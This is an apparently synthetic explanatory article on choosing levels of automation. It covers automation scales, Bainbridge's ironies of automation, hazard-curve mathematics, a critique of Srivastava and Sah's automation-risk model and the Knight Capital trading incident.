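# Partial or full automation: where the best level lies in human-machine systems

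## What is being chosen when one chooses a level of automation?

Automation means giving a machine, usually a computer, work that a person used to do. The machine seldom takes over all of the work. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude while the crew plans the descent, and software marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to identify. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has over that task, ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have argued since at least the 1970s about where in that range designers should stop. People who disagree about the best level are often choosing different things.

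An alarm sounds in the control room of a chemical plant because a reactor's temperature reading is climbing. The right response might be to open a cooling valve, shut the reactor down, or ignore a faulty sensor. At the manual level, the operator reads the instruments, works out the cause and acts. At the advice level, an alarm-handling system proposes opening the valve, which stays closed until the operator opens it. At the next level, the system announces that it will open the valve in thirty seconds and does so unless the operator vetoes it. At the fully automatic level, the system opens the valve without waiting for the operator.

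Suppose the plant's owner knew the expected harm at each of these four settings, counting everything that person and machine together get wrong. Plotting this harm against the level of automation gives a hazard curve. If harm is lowest at advice or veto, the task has an interior optimum, meaning the best level lies strictly between no automation and full automation. If harm is lowest at manual or fully automatic, the task has a corner solution.

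### The scales

The best-known scale comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a distant operator might share control of an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors with a computer, and they described ten levels of sharing. In the wording that later authors usually give, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
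2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

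The plant's manual setting is level 1, its advice setting level 4 and its veto setting level 6. "Fully automatic" could be any level from 7 to 10, which differ mostly in how much the operator is told. This matters because an operator who hears about a wrongly opened valve can still close it.

The scale ranks levels of automation but does not measure the distances between them. Nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, so "halfway" has no fixed meaning. An intermediate level can still be best, because that only requires it to perform better than both extremes. But claims about how steeply harm rises from one level to the next require a real measure of the distance between levels. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

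A single scale also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree. In the control room, information acquisition is sampling the sensors and highlighting the important alarms. Information analysis is working out that a pump has stalled. Action selection is deciding to turn the cooling valve, and action implementation is turning it. A plant could fully automate the diagnosis and leave the valve to an operator. Its level of automation is therefore a profile of four settings, and the ten-level list mainly describes the setting for action selection. Parasuraman and colleagues choose among such profiles primarily by their effects on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability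 and the consequences of bad decisions.

Researchers who want a single measure use the degree of automation, which counts both higher levels and later stages as more automation. It can rank two systems when level and stage put them in the same order, but not when one system automates an early stage heavily and the other automates a late stage lightly. For example, neither fully automatic diagnosis nor tentative advice on what to do is "more automated" in any sense that people could agree on, so a curve plotted against the degree of automation cannot compare them.

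Driving has its own scale of six levels, which the engineering body SAE International names in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The right-hand column below follows SAE International's plain-language chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

| Level | Official name | What the person in the driver's seat has to do |
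|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive; the car at most warns or helps for a moment |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive and supervise while the car steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drive and supervise while the car steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Take over when the feature requests it |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, within the limited conditions the feature covers |
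| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, in any conditions |

The main divide falls between Levels 2 and 3, where the system starts to perform the entire driving task. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of the first edition, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative", so they do not rank systems by safety. They also describe people's duties rather than their actual behaviour. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. A crash record for "Level 2" therefore covers both attentive supervisors and people reading their phones, without distinguishing between them.

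In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use this scale and found a gap between what the scale explains and what these groups understand or need. They still call it the prevalent taxonomy and concede that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

### Authority, share of cases, accuracy

The levels of driving automation describe two different things. The lower steps change authority within a task, meaning who has to do what during a single trip. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 increases the share of cases the machine handles alone. A Level 4 taxi already needs no human driver within its permitted conditions, and a Level 5 car extends this to a wider range of trips.

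Economists use the word in another sense. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides how accurate an AI system to pay for. Greater accuracy saves more human working time on the part of the task that AI could do. There is no automation if the system saves none of that time, partial automation if it saves some, and full automation if it saves all of it. Full automation in this sense can still leave work for a person. If AI could take over only 60% of the hours in a job, a person still does the other 40% after full automation.

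These three quantities can have different optima in the same control room. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 alarms sound in a month, 900 of a familiar kind and 100 strange ones. The machine mishandles 1 of the familiar alarms and 20 of the strange ones, while the operator would mishandle 9 of the familiar alarms and 5 of the strange ones. There are 21 errors if the machine handles every alarm, 14 if the operator does, and 6 if the machine handles the familiar alarms and the operator the strange ones. The best share for the machine is therefore 90%, an interior optimum, yet authority over each alarm is at an extreme because either the machine or the operator decides alone.

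The operator could also see the machine's advice on the strange alarms. If the advice reduces errors there from 5 to 3, the best level of authority on those alarms is partial as well. If it misleads the operator and errors rise to 8, the owner should switch it off and leave those alarms to the operator alone. The owner also chooses how accurate the system is. A much better system might mishandle only 2 of the strange alarms, in which case it should handle all 1,000 alarms. The owner may still keep the less accurate system because it is cheaper. That is an intermediate choice of accuracy, and it is compatible with full machine authority over nine alarms in ten.

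A finding that "partial automation is best" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect the automation is partial. Evidence that a hospital should send easy scans to software and hard ones to doctors is not evidence for or against having a doctor check the software's readings.

### Who is there when it fails

"Fully automatic" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity probably causes more trouble than the others. It can mean full automation with a standby operator, where the machine does the whole task but the designers expect a person to notice failures and take over. It can also mean unattended automation, where the machine handles its own failures too, perhaps by shutting the reactor down. People may still maintain and adjust an unattended system, but they have no role in the immediate response to a failure.

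In driving, the division between automation that needs a standby operator and automation that can run unattended falls between Levels 3 and 4. The 2021 revision of the SAE standard uses the term "fallback-ready user" at Level 3, according to *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* in the trade magazine Assembly, although it also allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4. Many laboratory comparisons do not make this distinction. In a common design, the machine runs the task, the experimenters make it fail, and the participants have to carry on by hand. How well they do is called return-to-manual performance. If an intermediate level does best in such a test, it has outperformed automation with a standby operator, but it has not been compared with unattended automation.

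The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of work in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Human factors researchers use three terms for the problems in these standby jobs.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. In the control room it means seeing that the temperature is rising, understanding that coolant flow has dropped, and foreseeing that the reactor will pass its limit in four minutes. Critics say the concept can be circular when people attribute an operator's bad response to lost awareness and then cite that response as evidence of the loss. This objection is weaker when experimenters measure awareness separately, for instance by asking operators about the state of the system.

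The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance that automation causes in the people who must take over from it. Because they have been watching instead of controlling, they understand the process less well and their skills may have declined. Complacency is a narrower term for relying too much on automation and checking it too little, typically after it has worked without trouble for a long time. Checking somewhat less is sensible when a machine almost never errs, so it is hard to say how much checking would have been enough.

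Bainbridge's classic paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Mostly he has to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and physical skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After long enough in front of an automatic plant, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and he has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and the work calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks the current knowledge of the process that he would have gained by controlling it, and an emergency doesn't give him the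 time that manual operators took to build it. Bainbridge notes that they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Monitoring is also difficult. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, she holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. The operator must also judge whether the computer is deciding well, although it was installed because it decides better than the operator. As a result, the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

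Bainbridge's argument only partly supports the middle of the scale. She draws on industrial practice and earlier experiments and does not test one level against another. She objects to the standby role, which can be avoided in two ways. One is to keep the person in active control with the computer's help, although she cites a study in which such help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The other is to automate fully. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine shut itself down. Where a failure runs its course within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she would not build the plant. This second option is not always available, because an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply stop.

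### Best for what?

The remaining choice is the objective. An owner may want the least harm, the least total cost (harm, wages and equipment together), or the best routine performance, which is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works as intended. Demonstrations show routine performance, which can improve with more automation while the rare failures get worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect. The figures below, again invented, are in thousands of dollars a year for the control room.

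| Setting | Harm in routine running | Harm when the machine fails | Total harm | Staff and equipment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Advice | 50 | 10 | 60 | 310 | 370 |
| Action unless vetoed | 30 | 40 | 70 | 220 | 290 |
| Automatic, standby operator | 20 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 320 |
| Automatic, unattended | 20 | 30 | 50 | 280 | 330 |

If we set aside the last row for now, the automatic system with a standby operator has the best routine performance, advice does the least harm, and the veto setting is cheapest because one operator can cover more of the plant. Three sensible people could agree on every fact in the same four rows and still each recommend a different level.

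When the last row is included again, the cheapest setting is unchanged, but the safest is now the last one. Its extra sensors and automatic shutdown cost money, but they cut the harm from failures to a quarter of what it was with a standby operator. A study that compared only the first four settings would correctly report an interior optimum for safety among those four. But if the shutdown system worked less well, and the harm from failures were 60 instead of 30, advice would be the safest setting again.

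## How does the shape of the hazard curve place the optimum?

If a task has five settings with known costs, as in the control-room table, we can find the best one by comparing those costs. To determine which kinds of task have an interior optimum, we need a curve and a few facts about slopes.

Let A be the level of automation, from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully automatic). Let T(A) be the total expected cost at that level, which is expected harm, measured in money, plus wages and equipment. Someone who cares only about safety can leave out wages and equipment, which makes T the hazard curve. The same tests work for both versions of T but often give different answers.

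### Slopes and curvature

If T falls as A rises from 0, so that its slope T′(0) is negative, a little automation is better than none. If T is still rising as A reaches 1, so that T′(1) is positive, slightly less than full automation is better than full automation. A curve without jumps must have a lowest point somewhere in the range, so when both conditions hold, the optimum lies strictly between the two ends. The slope there is zero, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the cost.

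An interior optimum can also exist without these conditions. Suppose light use of a system raises T because the staff have to learn it, but moderate use brings T down, possibly below its value at either end. A manager who tried a little automation, saw T rise and stopped would never find that optimum. The opposite mistake is to settle for the first dip. In the invented control room, total harm was 100, 60, 70, 140 and 50 from manual to unattended. It dips at the advice setting but is lowest at the unattended setting.

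A convex curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and a concave curve never drops below it. Suppose T is concave, with T(0) = 80 and T(1) = 50. The line between the ends runs from 80 down to 50, so T never drops below 50 and no intermediate level can beat full automation. The same reasoning works for any pair of end values, so a concave total always has its minimum at an endpoint.

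The slope of a convex total T never decreases as automation A rises, so the slopes at the two ends determine where the minimum lies. If the slope is zero or positive at A = 0, no level beats manual operation. If it is zero or negative at A = 1, no level beats full automation. Otherwise T falls at 0 and rises at 1, and the optimum is interior. Harm that accelerates with automation therefore isn't enough to make partial automation best, because manual operation is best when harm rises from the start and nothing offsets it.

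The endpoint result also holds when a designer chooses several settings at once. According to *NP/CLP Equivalence* (2015), a mathematical paper on information processing, Heinz Bauer had proved a general version by 1960. It implies that a continuous concave cost function on a closed, bounded region without dents or holes reaches its minimum at an extreme point of the region. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, each running from manual to automatic, form a region with sixteen such points. If total cost is concave in all four settings together, at least one of the best designs gives each stage wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. Fourteen of the sixteen designs mix the two, for example by pairing fully automatic diagnosis with a hand-operated valve, so a job can be partly automated even when each stage is fully manual or fully automatic.

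### Straight, U-shaped, humped, S-shaped and stepped curves

We get total cost by adding the cost of human work to the hazard curve. If that cost falls linearly as automation increases, adding it tilts the curve without changing its curvature.

A straight hazard curve stays straight after the tilt, so its lowest point is at one end, unless the tilted line is flat and every level is equally good. The best choice is therefore full automation or none, and a small change in wages can reverse it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that replace workers, includes a similar case. Each firm's profit rises in a straight line with its automation rate, so each firm automates fully. The paper also derives intermediate rates, but only when the cost saving from automation falls within a limited range. Costs can also add the curvature needed for an intermediate optimum, as they do when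 each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last.

If hazard follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as automation increases, partial automation is safest. The curve does not have to be convex, since its sides may flatten out near the top. If other costs rise or fall steeply enough with automation, total cost is lowest with either no automation or full automation, even though partial automation is still safest.

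If the hazard curve rises and then falls, intermediate levels of automation are the most hazardous and the optimum lies at one end. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) reports an argument that the curve for driving has this shape. Proponents of the argument speak of an "uncanny valley", meaning a dip in safety and thus a hump in hazard. They argue that intermediate levels, at which a person has to monitor the automated car, may be especially hazardous because people cannot stay vigilant for long. If they are right, small steps away from manual driving increase the hazard even where full automation would be safest. Choosing between the two ends requires knowing the harm at each, because the slope nearby does not show which is safer. It also requires knowing whether "full automation" includes a standby operator.

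An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, so it is convex at low levels of automation and concave at high ones. It might describe a review process that copes well with a small loss of staff but breaks down after a larger one. By the time the curve levels off, most failures are already getting through. Once human work is included, total cost can have one low point at a modest level of automation and another at full automation.

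A stepped hazard curve is flat except where it jumps. Harm might stay constant while the operator has to approve each action, then jump once approval is no longer required. The curve's slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so finding the optimum requires comparing levels directly. If the hazard only jumps upward and the cost of human work falls steadily as automation increases, the candidates are full automation and the last level before each jump. Driving automation levels also need direct comparison. SAE International describes them as "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression", so a chart of harm by SAE level has six separate values.

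### What changes when somebody relabels the scale

Scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's fix only the order of the levels, so we can choose the spacing between them. That choice can change the shape of the hazard curve even when the plant stays the same. Suppose the manual, advice and automatic settings have expected harms of 0, 25 and 100, with manual at A = 0 and automatic at A = 1. If we place advice at A = 0.5, the straight line between the endpoints passes through 50 there. The actual harm of 25 is below the line, so the three points look convex. If we place advice at A = 0.1, the line passes through 10 there, the harm of 25 is above it, and the points look concave.

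The spacing between settings doesn't affect whether an intermediate one is best. If the harms were 40, 25 and 100, advice would be best wherever we placed it between the ends. Spacing also doesn't affect whether the curve falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. The same is true of the two slope conditions if we read them as comparisons between neighbouring settings. But spacing can change whether the curve is straight, convex or concave.

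One remedy is to measure automation in real units, such as the share of human review hours that the machine saves. A = 0.5 then means that the machine saves half of the review hours, and any bend in the hazard curve comes from the task itself. At a constant hourly wage, the cost of review falls in a straight line as A rises.

### Srivastava and Sah's model

A recent attempt to write the trade-off as an equation comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

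E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of F, a system failure such as a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, H, when the level of automation is A. E[S | H] is the average severity, S, when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah focus mainly on the middle factor, because a company can lower it without making the AI more accurate. If executing a failed output always causes harm, and nothing else does, this factor is the probability that a failed output gets executed. A company can test that probability by measuring how quickly people notice failures and how easily they can stop the system.

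They then add the costs of running the system:

TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

TC is total cost per decision, C_auto is the direct cost of automation and C_oversight is the cost of human oversight. Both running costs fall as A rises. To find the cheapest level, Srivastava and Sah set the slope of the whole sum to zero:

C_auto′(A) + C_oversight′(A) + P(F) × E[S | H] × P′(H | F, A) = 0

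Primes denote derivatives with respect to A. At the level of A that satisfies this first-order condition, a small increase in automation would save as much in running costs as it would add in expected loss.

The slope can be zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Srivastava and Sah therefore add that the solution is the lowest point overall if both running-cost curves and P(H | F, A) are convex. This is correct, but they never discuss the case where the cheapest level is 0 or 1. Their theorem states that the cheapest level satisfies the first-order condition, which need not be true in that case. They also describe the total as strictly convex, although three straight lines meet their conditions and add up to a straight line, which is not strictly convex and has no single lowest point between 0 and 1.

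Their example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loan applications supplies numbers for a test. The system fails in 3% of decisions, and a failure that causes harm costs $50,000 on average. If every failure got through, the expected loss would be 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500 per decision. Now add an assumption of our own, that full human review costs c dollars per decision and the cost falls in a straight line to zero at full automation. If the direct cost of automation is the same at every level, we can ignore it, and the quantity to minimise is

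T(A) = 1,500 × P(H | F, A) + c(1 − A)

Suppose P(H | F, A) equals A², which is convex. The slope of T is then 3,000A − c, which is zero at A = c/3,000. The best level is 0.2 if review costs $600 per decision and 0.67 if it costs $2,000. Full automation is cheapest once review costs $3,000 or more, so even this convex curve has an interior optimum only for some review costs.

Suppose instead that P(H | F, A) equals the square root of A. This curve also runs from 0 to 1, but it is concave, so it rises fastest at the start. The table gives total cost per decision in dollars.

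| Curve and review cost | A = 0 | A = 0.2 | A = 0.67 | A = 1 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A², c = $600 | 600 | 540 | 867 | 1,500 | 0.2 |
| A², c = $2,000 | 2,000 | 1,660 | 1,333 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| √A, c = $600 | 600 | 1,151 | 1,425 | 1,500 | 0 |
| √A, c = $2,000 | 2,000 | 2,271 | 1,891 | 1,500 | 1 |

With the square-root hazard curve, the best level jumps from no automation to full automation as the review cost passes $1,500. The first-order condition is misleading here because it finds the highest total instead of the lowest. At c = $2,000, its only solution is A = 0.14, where the total is $2,281 per decision.

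The two curves in the table describe different situations, rather than one situation relabelled, because both use a scale on which review cost falls in a straight line. If we define a new scale B as A⁴, the convex curve A² becomes the concave curve √B, but review cost no longer falls in a straight line. The optimum is still the same real arrangement, now labelled 0.0016 instead of 0.2.

Srivastava and Sah leave the true form of the curve open and mention logistic (a kind of S-curve), linear and threshold forms as possibilities. The same bank would get very different advice from each:

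- With a straight line, P(H | F, A) = A, the bank should stay manual if review costs less than $1,500 per decision and automate fully if it costs more.
- With a simple S-curve, 3A² − 2A³, the best level creeps up to 0.25 as the review cost rises towards about $1,690, then jumps to full automation.
- With a threshold, where 10% of failures cause harm up to A = 0.6 and 90% above it, the best level stays at 0.6 for any positive review cost below $3,000.

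### What the model leaves out

Expected loss is lowest at A = 0 in all of these examples. This result is hard to avoid because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when the AI system fails and its failure goes through. A loan officer who wrongly approves a bad loan therefore causes no loss in their model. As long as more automation lets more failures through, manual work is always safest, and automation can be optimal only because of running costs. An interior optimum in this model therefore minimises total cost, but its expected loss is higher than that of manual work.

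Suppose human mistakes cost $600 per decision at A = 0, and this cost falls linearly as the machine takes over. This adds a term of the same form as a $600 review cost. If the machine's failures follow A², the safest level of automation is now 0.2, before counting wages.

A quarter of a century earlier, the human factors researchers Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It weighs the misses and false alarms of both by what they cost and by how often failures occur. In an invented example, failures occur 1% of the time. A person misses 20% of them and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has failed, while the machine's rates are 5% for both. If a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $100, the expected cost per check is about $3 for the person and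 $5.45 for the machine. If a miss costs $10,000, the expected cost rises to about $21 for the person but only about $10 for the machine, so the higher stakes make the machine the better choice. Srivastava and Sah derive the opposite as a general result, that the best level of automation falls as severity rises, because they count only the machine's errors.

They also assume that P(F) does not depend on A, but they give two reasons to doubt this. Companies may test highly automated systems more carefully, and such systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. If extra testing lowered the failure rate linearly from 3% at A = 0 to 1.5% at A = 1, the best level under the A² curve with a $2,000 review cost would move from 0.67 to full automation.

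Severity may also change with A. When AI agents take sequences of actions on their own, errors can pile up before anyone notices, and Srivastava and Sah point out that this raises both the chance of harm and its severity. If average severity grew in proportion to A, the concave square-root curve would give a convex loss curve, because √A × A = A^1.5. At a $2,000 review cost, the best level would then be 0.79 instead of 1, so placing the optimum would require estimating how severity changes with A as well as P(H | F, A).

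The values of P(H | F, A) are assumptions too. In the loan example, the probability is 0.15 when A is 0.1 and 0.85 when A is 0.9, which gives an expected loss of $225 per decision with heavy human review and $1,275 with little. These two points show that harm rises with A, but not whether the curve bends. The straight line 0.0625 + 0.875A passes through both, and so does the slightly convex curve 0.1075 + 0.375A + 0.5A², which also stays between 0 and 1. If review costs $1,400 per decision, full automation is cheapest under the straight line, while the best level under the curve is A = 0.56.

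Srivastava and Sah suppose that the extra oversight costs $100,000 a month for 1,000 applications, or $100 per decision. Moving from A = 0.9 to A = 0.1 saves $1,050 per decision in expected loss, so they calculate a large net benefit. If both costs are linear in A, though, every further step towards manual work also saves over ten times what it costs, so the bank should not automate at all. The example supports more review at a bank that has almost none, but it doesn't locate an interior optimum.

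The meaning of A is also unsettled. Srivastava and Sah define it as the largest of three scores:

- who decides, which scores 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides
- how little ability people have to override the system
- how slowly a failure comes to light

Taking the largest score should give a fully automatic loan pipeline a 1 and a pipeline in which people approve the larger loans at least 0.5, but Srivastava and Sah give them 0.9 and 0.1. It also hides the difference between unattended automation and automation with a standby operator, because any system that decides alone scores 1, whether it is a fast automatic shutdown or has a bored operator standing by. Srivastava and Sah leave measuring the hazard curve to future studies of incident records, but those studies would first need a better-defined scale.

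### The Knight Capital case

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with a trading disaster. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, flooded the market with unintended orders for 45 minutes. They put the loss at $440 million, the level of automation at about 0.9 and the greatest possible loss at about $500 million. They write $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that P(F) was about 0.98, "near-certain failure risk".

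This inference doesn't work. The left side of the equation should be an expected loss, an average over all the ways the day could have gone, but the paper uses the actual loss. If the chance of failure had been one in a thousand, Knight would have lost the same amount on the day it failed. A failure chance of 0.98 would also mean Knight should have expected a disaster at almost every software release.

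The estimate of P(F) is also sensitive to its inputs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stockbrokers, investigated the incident and put the loss at more than $460 million in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That loss would make P(F) about 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even with a loss of $440 million, P(F) is above 1 if we use the 0.85 that Srivastava and Sah assign to A = 0.9 in their loan example.

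They also estimate that lowering A to 0.3, with kill switches and human approval of unusual orders, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. Better testing that reduced P(F) to 0.1 would have cut it to $45 million. The $74 million estimate depends on the doubtful P(F) of 0.98 and on an assumed P(H | F, A) of 0.15, the value used for A = 0.1 in the loan example. The $45 million estimate replaces the 0.98 with 0.1, which is also an assumption.

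The SEC's findings also make it hard to say whether Knight had too much automation or too little. The trouble began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers and nobody checked his work. The old code on that server did not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The system made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff did not act on them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up on a monitor that produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

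Knight had no automatic control that would stop new orders once the firm exceeded a set amount of risk. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the order system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order describes human checks that might have prevented the disaster, such as having a second person review the installation, and automatic checks that might have contained it. Srivastava and Sah count a kill switch as a reduction in A, but installing one automates more of the job, both in ordinary language and in Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. Someone who read only that harm rises with A could therefore remove the kind of automatic controls that Knight needed.

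The case also raises the question of whether average loss is the right thing to minimise. An average counts one chance in a thousand of losing $460 million the same as a certain loss of $460,000. A firm that would not survive the larger loss may prefer to set a minimum standard for what happens when things go wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that chooses how much human checking capacity to maintain. When the organisation minimises expected loss, it gives little weight to rare interruptions, such as a system change that disables the checker. A standard that applies during every interruption can require more capacity, however rare interruptions are. In one set of calculations, more precise checking lowers the organisation's best achievable cost per period from 1.835 to 0.701, but it also makes the same standard more expensive to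 meet. An organisation can therefore minimise its cost and still fall short of the standard.

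## Why might hazard fall and then rise as automation increases?

A middle level of automation can be the safest only if automation prevents some errors and causes others. In Srivastava and Sah's model, automation only causes errors, so manual work is always safest. If the model also included the errors that automation prevents, hazard could fall at first and then rise as automation increases.

### A hazard curve in two parts

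Suppose a machine handles a stream of cases, such as the alarms in the control room, and fails on a fraction q of them. On the rest it works as intended, and the person and machine together make an error with probability r(A), which falls as the level of automation A rises. When the machine fails, the person has to rescue the case by hand. The probability that the rescue goes wrong is f(A), which rises with A. If every error does the same harm, the hazard per case is

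H(A) = (1 − q) × r(A) + q × f(A)

At A = 0 the two error rates have to be equal, because a machine that does nothing can't make matters worse by failing.

In an invented example, let r(A) = 0.10 − 0.08A and f(A) = 0.10 + 0.80A². A person working by hand gets 10% of cases wrong. Under full automation with a standby operator, only 2% of cases go wrong while the machine works, but the operator misses 90% of the machine's failures.

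| Level A | Routine error r | Error after a failure f | Hazard if q = 0.10 | Hazard if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.45 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.550 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 0.108 | 0.029 |

If the machine fails on one case in ten, hazard is lowest at A = 0.45, and full automation is more hazardous than no automation. If it fails on one case in a hundred, with the same two error curves, hazard keeps falling all the way to full automation.

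More automation reduces routine errors but increases errors after failures. At level A, removing one percentage point of routine error adds 20A points of error after failures. This ratio is the slope of f divided by the downward slope of r, or 1.6A/0.08. More automation lowers the overall hazard as long as the ratio is below (1 − q)/q, the number of routine cases per failure. When q is 0.10, there are nine routine cases per failure, and the ratio reaches nine at A = 0.45, so the owner should stop there. When q is 0.01, there are 99, and the ratio never exceeds 20, so the owner should automate fully. Full automation becomes the best choice once there are 20 routine cases per failure, which corresponds to a q of about 0.048.

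If f is instead the straight line 0.10 + 0.80A, which has the same values at both ends, each increase in automation adds ten times as much risk per failure as it removes per routine case. Full automation is then best if there are more than ten routine cases per failure, and manual work is best if there are fewer. At exactly ten, where the failure rate q is about 0.091, all levels tie. No failure rate makes a middle level better than both ends.

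Hazard is lowest at a middle level only if each unit reduction in routine error, r, brings a larger increase in f as automation rises. This can happen even when f rises in a straight line, because early automation often removes the easy errors and leaves less for later automation to remove. For example, if r follows 0.10 − 0.16A + 0.08A², it falls from 0.10 to 0.02 but flattens as A increases. With the straight-line f and a q of 0.10, hazard is lowest at A = 0.44. Respacing the levels could change the curvature of r and f separately, but it would not change how much f increases per unit reduction in r for a given real change in automation.

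The assumption that every error is equally harmful is doubtful, because a machine may fail on exactly the most dangerous cases. Suppose errors on those cases are ten times as harmful as others. In the first example with a q of 0.01, each failure now counts as ten, so there are 9.9 routine cases per weighted failure. The best level drops from full automation to about 0.5.

This account applies to automation that relies on a person to take over when it fails. The failure term is different for unattended automation, and hazard may fall again once no takeover is needed.

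### The lumberjack effect as a theory

In these terms, the lumberjack effect is the claim that r falls and f rises as the degree of automation increases. The name comes from felling trees, where the tallest have the farthest to fall. The proposed explanation is that when a machine does more of the task, operators have less to do and spend the spare time on other work. Their attention to the automated task then drops, which reduces their situation awareness and leaves them poorly prepared to take over when the machine stops. Researchers have tested the claim by pooling the results of experiments.

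The lumberjack effect alone does not show that an intermediate level of automation is best. In the straight-line example, every increase in automation improves routine performance and worsens performance after a failure, as the theory predicts, yet the best level is always at one end of the scale. To find the best level, a designer also needs to know how much each further increase worsens performance after a failure and how often the machine fails.

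The theory gives clearer advice if f stays flat for a while before it rises. Along the flat stretch, more automation reduces routine errors without making outcomes worse after a failure, so the designer should automate at least to the end of it. For example, if q is 0.10 and f stays at 0.10 up to A = 0.7, then rises linearly to 0.90 at full automation, stopping at 0.7 gives a hazard of 0.050, less than half the hazard at either end. Beyond 0.7, f rises about 33 times as fast as the routine error rate falls, so stopping there is right unless the machine fails on fewer than about 3% of cases.

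### Why operators do worse after a failure

In 1976, Curry and Gai divided an operator's response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it, according to a review of failure-detection research by MITRE, an American research organisation. The operator can go wrong at any of these steps if his mental model of the system doesn't match reality, and automation can interfere with all three.

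People are less likely to detect a failure when nobody is monitoring the automation. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a Lockheed L-1011 that flew into the Florida Everglades in 1972. The whole crew was working on a faulty landing-gear light, and nobody noticed that someone had accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. About two decades later, the crew of an Airbus A300 off the Florida coast believed that the autothrottle was controlling their speed. It had disengaged, and the aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set and stalled. The review doesn't attribute either accident to a malfunction in the automation. The failures counted in q must therefore include every case in which the automation isn't doing what the operator thinks it is.

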